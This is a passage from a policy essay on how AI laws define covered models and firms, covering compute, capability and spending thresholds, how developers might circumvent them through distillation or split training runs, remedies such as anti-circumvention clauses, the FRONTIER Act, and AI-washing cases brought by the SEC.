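| Function | The stated purpose, or the weight that staff give to the output | None, though human review takes time | Staff who see how colleagues use the output, or an inspector who knows the tool exists |
| Inference | The learned parts, which people replace with rules | Small for simple scoring, prohibitive for language and images | Anyone with complete development records |
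| Compute | Where the computation takes place, for example in a teacher model or after training | Small for a particular skill, larger for broad ability | Data centres can see large training runs, but often only the developer knows what they were for |
| Capability | The test result, or the ability itself | None to understate a score, but the whole ability if the company removes it | Outside testers with full access, or users after release |

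Function tests cost the least to escape when software only advises people. Escaping them costs more for the hiring pipeline, because the employer wants it to reject applicants without human help, and paying a real reviewer would remove much of the saving.

LawAI's comment on California's draft report, which its two authors wrote in a personal capacity, calls training compute difficult to circumvent. This is fair for very large training runs, which need scarce chips and a lot of energy. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators can track those resources to see which companies are scaling up. But the comment also recognises that distillation is a serious obstacle. Regulators can't tell from an electricity bill whether a company was training a teacher model, training its student or serving customers.

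A developer might also hide a large run by dividing it. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article from 2024, discusses proposals that data centres identify customers who use enough computation to train a large model. If a developer split 10^26 FLOP equally among four data centres, each would perform 2.5 × 10^25, below a reporting threshold of 10^26. The model would still exceed a legal threshold for total compute, but the regulator would have less evidence of it. Splitting the run is difficult because the developer would have to synchronise billions of changing parameters between sites. The article describes as unlikely the most extreme version, in which training is spread over millions of home devices.

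Capability tests differ from the others because a developer who changes a model to fall outside one also removes the risk, so there is no arbitrage. For example, a developer could escape a law that covers models that can break into computer networks by removing that ability. The developer can escape the law and keep the risk only if the test gives a misleading result or no result.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that tying legal duties to dangerous properties has a serious weakness, because it gives developers a reason not to look for those properties. The public relies on developers for much of what it knows about them. A legislature can make testing compulsory, but it then needs some other way to decide who has to test.

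### Closing the gaps

The most direct remedy is an anti-circumvention clause, which identifies a way of escaping the definition and rules it out. Yew and colleagues recommend clarifying that AI systems remain within the AI Act when companies add human reviewers or layers of ordinary software. But honest designs can look the same as evasive ones. A hospital may have a doctor review a system's output to avoid regulation, or because doctors catch errors. If the clause depends on motive, regulators have to prove why the hospital added the doctor, and if it depends only on the design, it removes a reason to add useful safeguards.

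According to the law firm Alston & Bird, New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation used more than $5 million of computation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments in March removed this clause, along with a requirement that the frontier model itself cost more than $100 million in compute. The law now follows California's wording much more closely. This simplifies compliance for companies that operate in both states, but it leaves out distilled models unless their own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

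Even the original clause might have missed the small-model agent. Training its 8-billion-parameter model would take roughly 500,000 hours on one H100 chip, or about $1.5 million at an assumed $3 an hour. Only heavy use of the teacher during training would push the cost above $5 million. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists other ways to derive a cheaper model from a capable one, such as pruning, which removes parts of a trained network. A clause that names only distillation would not cover these other methods.

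Lawmakers can use a rebuttable presumption, which makes a company prove that a rule should not apply to it. The AI Act does this for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A city could similarly presume that a hiring software's ranking influences the decision unless the employer's records show otherwise. An employer could then no longer escape the rule just by describing its process differently. However, honest employers would have to keep more records, inspectors would need the skill to judge those records, and someone would still have to find the employers who never disclosed their software.

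Counting related models together makes it harder to hide computation. Casper and colleagues would count all the computation a developer uses on a project, including teacher models and failed attempts, and would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They would exempt resources that other people release openly, because anyone can use them and the computation behind them is often impossible to trace.

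That exemption creates a loophole. A developer could use 6 × 10^25 FLOP to half-train a model, publish it, and then use another 6 × 10^25 to finish it, keeping each part below 10^26 even though the total is above it. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. California's law and New York's amended one already count a developer's later training of its own model.

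A wide count can make developers repeat the same paperwork for many similar models. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility of regulating developers or whole families of models instead. LawAI's comment suggests a compromise: near-identical models could share one set of documents, but rules against particular dangers would also cover distilled versions. Developers would also have to provide what Casper and colleagues call an itemised report, listing what they counted, what they left out and why. An auditor can check this report, although part of the count will always depend on judgement.

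### Combining tests with "and" or "or"

Combining tests can raise or lower the cost of escaping a definition, depending on how lawmakers join them. Suppose staying below a compute threshold would cost a developer $2 million in lost performance, and staying below a capability threshold would cost $10 million. If the law covers only models that exceed both thresholds, the developer can escape it for $2 million. If the law covers models that exceed either one, escaping it may cost $12 million.

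Casper and colleagues recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, so that exceeding either threshold brings a model under the rules. A developer can reduce its compute total by paying people to write training data, but this raises the cost, while having machines write the data does the reverse. The original RAISE Act covered only models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so a developer could escape it by reducing whichever was easier.

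An "or" rule has the drawback of covering more harmless models. LawAI's comment recommends using compute as a first filter and adding capability tests, which are closer to the actual risk. This limits the burden on developers, but in its simplest form it is an "and" rule, because nobody tests models below the compute threshold. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP adds an "or", but it also makes the law less predictable. Maldonado would go further and have a US government centre define frontier models by their relevant capabilities and regularly update the definition.

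### Regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid many of these problems by regulating large developers instead of particular models. In their illustrative wording, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It would cover all the developer's risky activities. A company that kept spending above the threshold could not escape the law by training a smaller model or distilling a large one.

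They think AI companies are more like banks than drug manufacturers. Regulators can assess a drug before it goes on sale because the manufacturer's later conduct rarely makes pills it has already shipped more dangerous. A bank's products can quickly become risky if the bank manages them badly, so many rules apply to the bank itself. They argue that AI models also keep changing, and that their safety depends on how the company monitors and protects them.

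Regulating the firm rather than each model can cover dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a spy might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or a hundred small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model that exceeds a compute threshold. Regulating the firm also avoids disputes about when an updated model counts as a new one, because the firm can report on its discoveries and major decisions at regular intervals.

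Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries, and reply that courts and regulators already know how to look behind such arrangements. Banking regulators, for example, can treat companies under common control as one. Few companies can build frontier models, so an attempt to split one up would be easy to notice. California's frontier AI statute applies the same idea when it adds up revenue. The text on Counsel Stack defines an affiliate as a person who controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another. Two independent companies that cooperate closely would not be affiliates under that definition, though they might count as one developer under Casper and colleagues' approach.

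A spending threshold still requires a definition of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording covers research that aims to produce models with broad abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company that spends $1.2 billion on AI could try to classify $300 million as work on narrower software or ordinary computing infrastructure. An auditor would then have to apply a function test to the company's accounts by deciding what the research was for.

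LawAI took the opposite view in a comment published three months before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. It argued that the special problems of advanced models come from the models themselves, not from their creators, who vary considerably, and that compute thresholds combined with other measures were preferable at the time. Two companies with the same budget may spend it very differently, so a spending threshold can cover a company whose models are harmless.

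A spending trigger can also miss dangerous models from companies that spend little. The developer of the small-model agent, for example, might spend only a few million dollars and so have no duties under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about subsidiaries. If dangerous abilities spread well beyond the largest companies, they think regulating those companies will still be necessary but may not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest, though they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Their proposal is also not meant for narrow software such as the scorecard.

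The choice of financial measure also affects which companies are exempt. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that thresholds based on compute or training costs will not protect small companies, and prefers revenue. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in exempting them. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything, and a revenue threshold would exempt it during that period.

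The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, combines several of these measures. Its main duties, including a published safety framework and an annual independent audit, apply to a developer that meets all of the following conditions:

- It has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- Together with its affiliates, it had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months.
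- Together with its affiliates, it spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the same period.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need assessments by government-licensed organisations.

A company must meet all of these conditions to be covered, so one could spend $20 billion and still escape by keeping every model below 10^26 operations. This is realistic, since some frontier models already use less. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so only Congress could respond if better training methods made the compute threshold too high. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports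 that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Selling ordinary software as AI

Companies sometimes have an incentive to claim the AI label rather than avoid it. Investors and customers may pay more for a product with AI in it, so some companies use the label for fixed rules or for work that people do by hand, a practice known as AI-washing.

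In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about AI. According to the SEC, Delphia had publicly claimed to use machine learning and its clients' data to choose investments, but it lacked the capability to do so. The firms paid a total of $400,000 in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

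The SEC didn't need a legal definition of AI to bring these cases, because it applied ordinary rules against misleading investors and clients and compared what the firms had claimed with what they did. A company that sold the rules engine as "AI-powered" could likewise be liable for misleading its customers. But the label would not make the engine an AI system under the EU's AI Act, because Article 3(1) depends on how the software works, not on how the company advertises it.

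A company may be tempted to tell investors that its hiring software learns from data while telling regulators that it only follows fixed rules. The claim to investors is often public, so an inspector can find it without access to the software and then ask for the development records.
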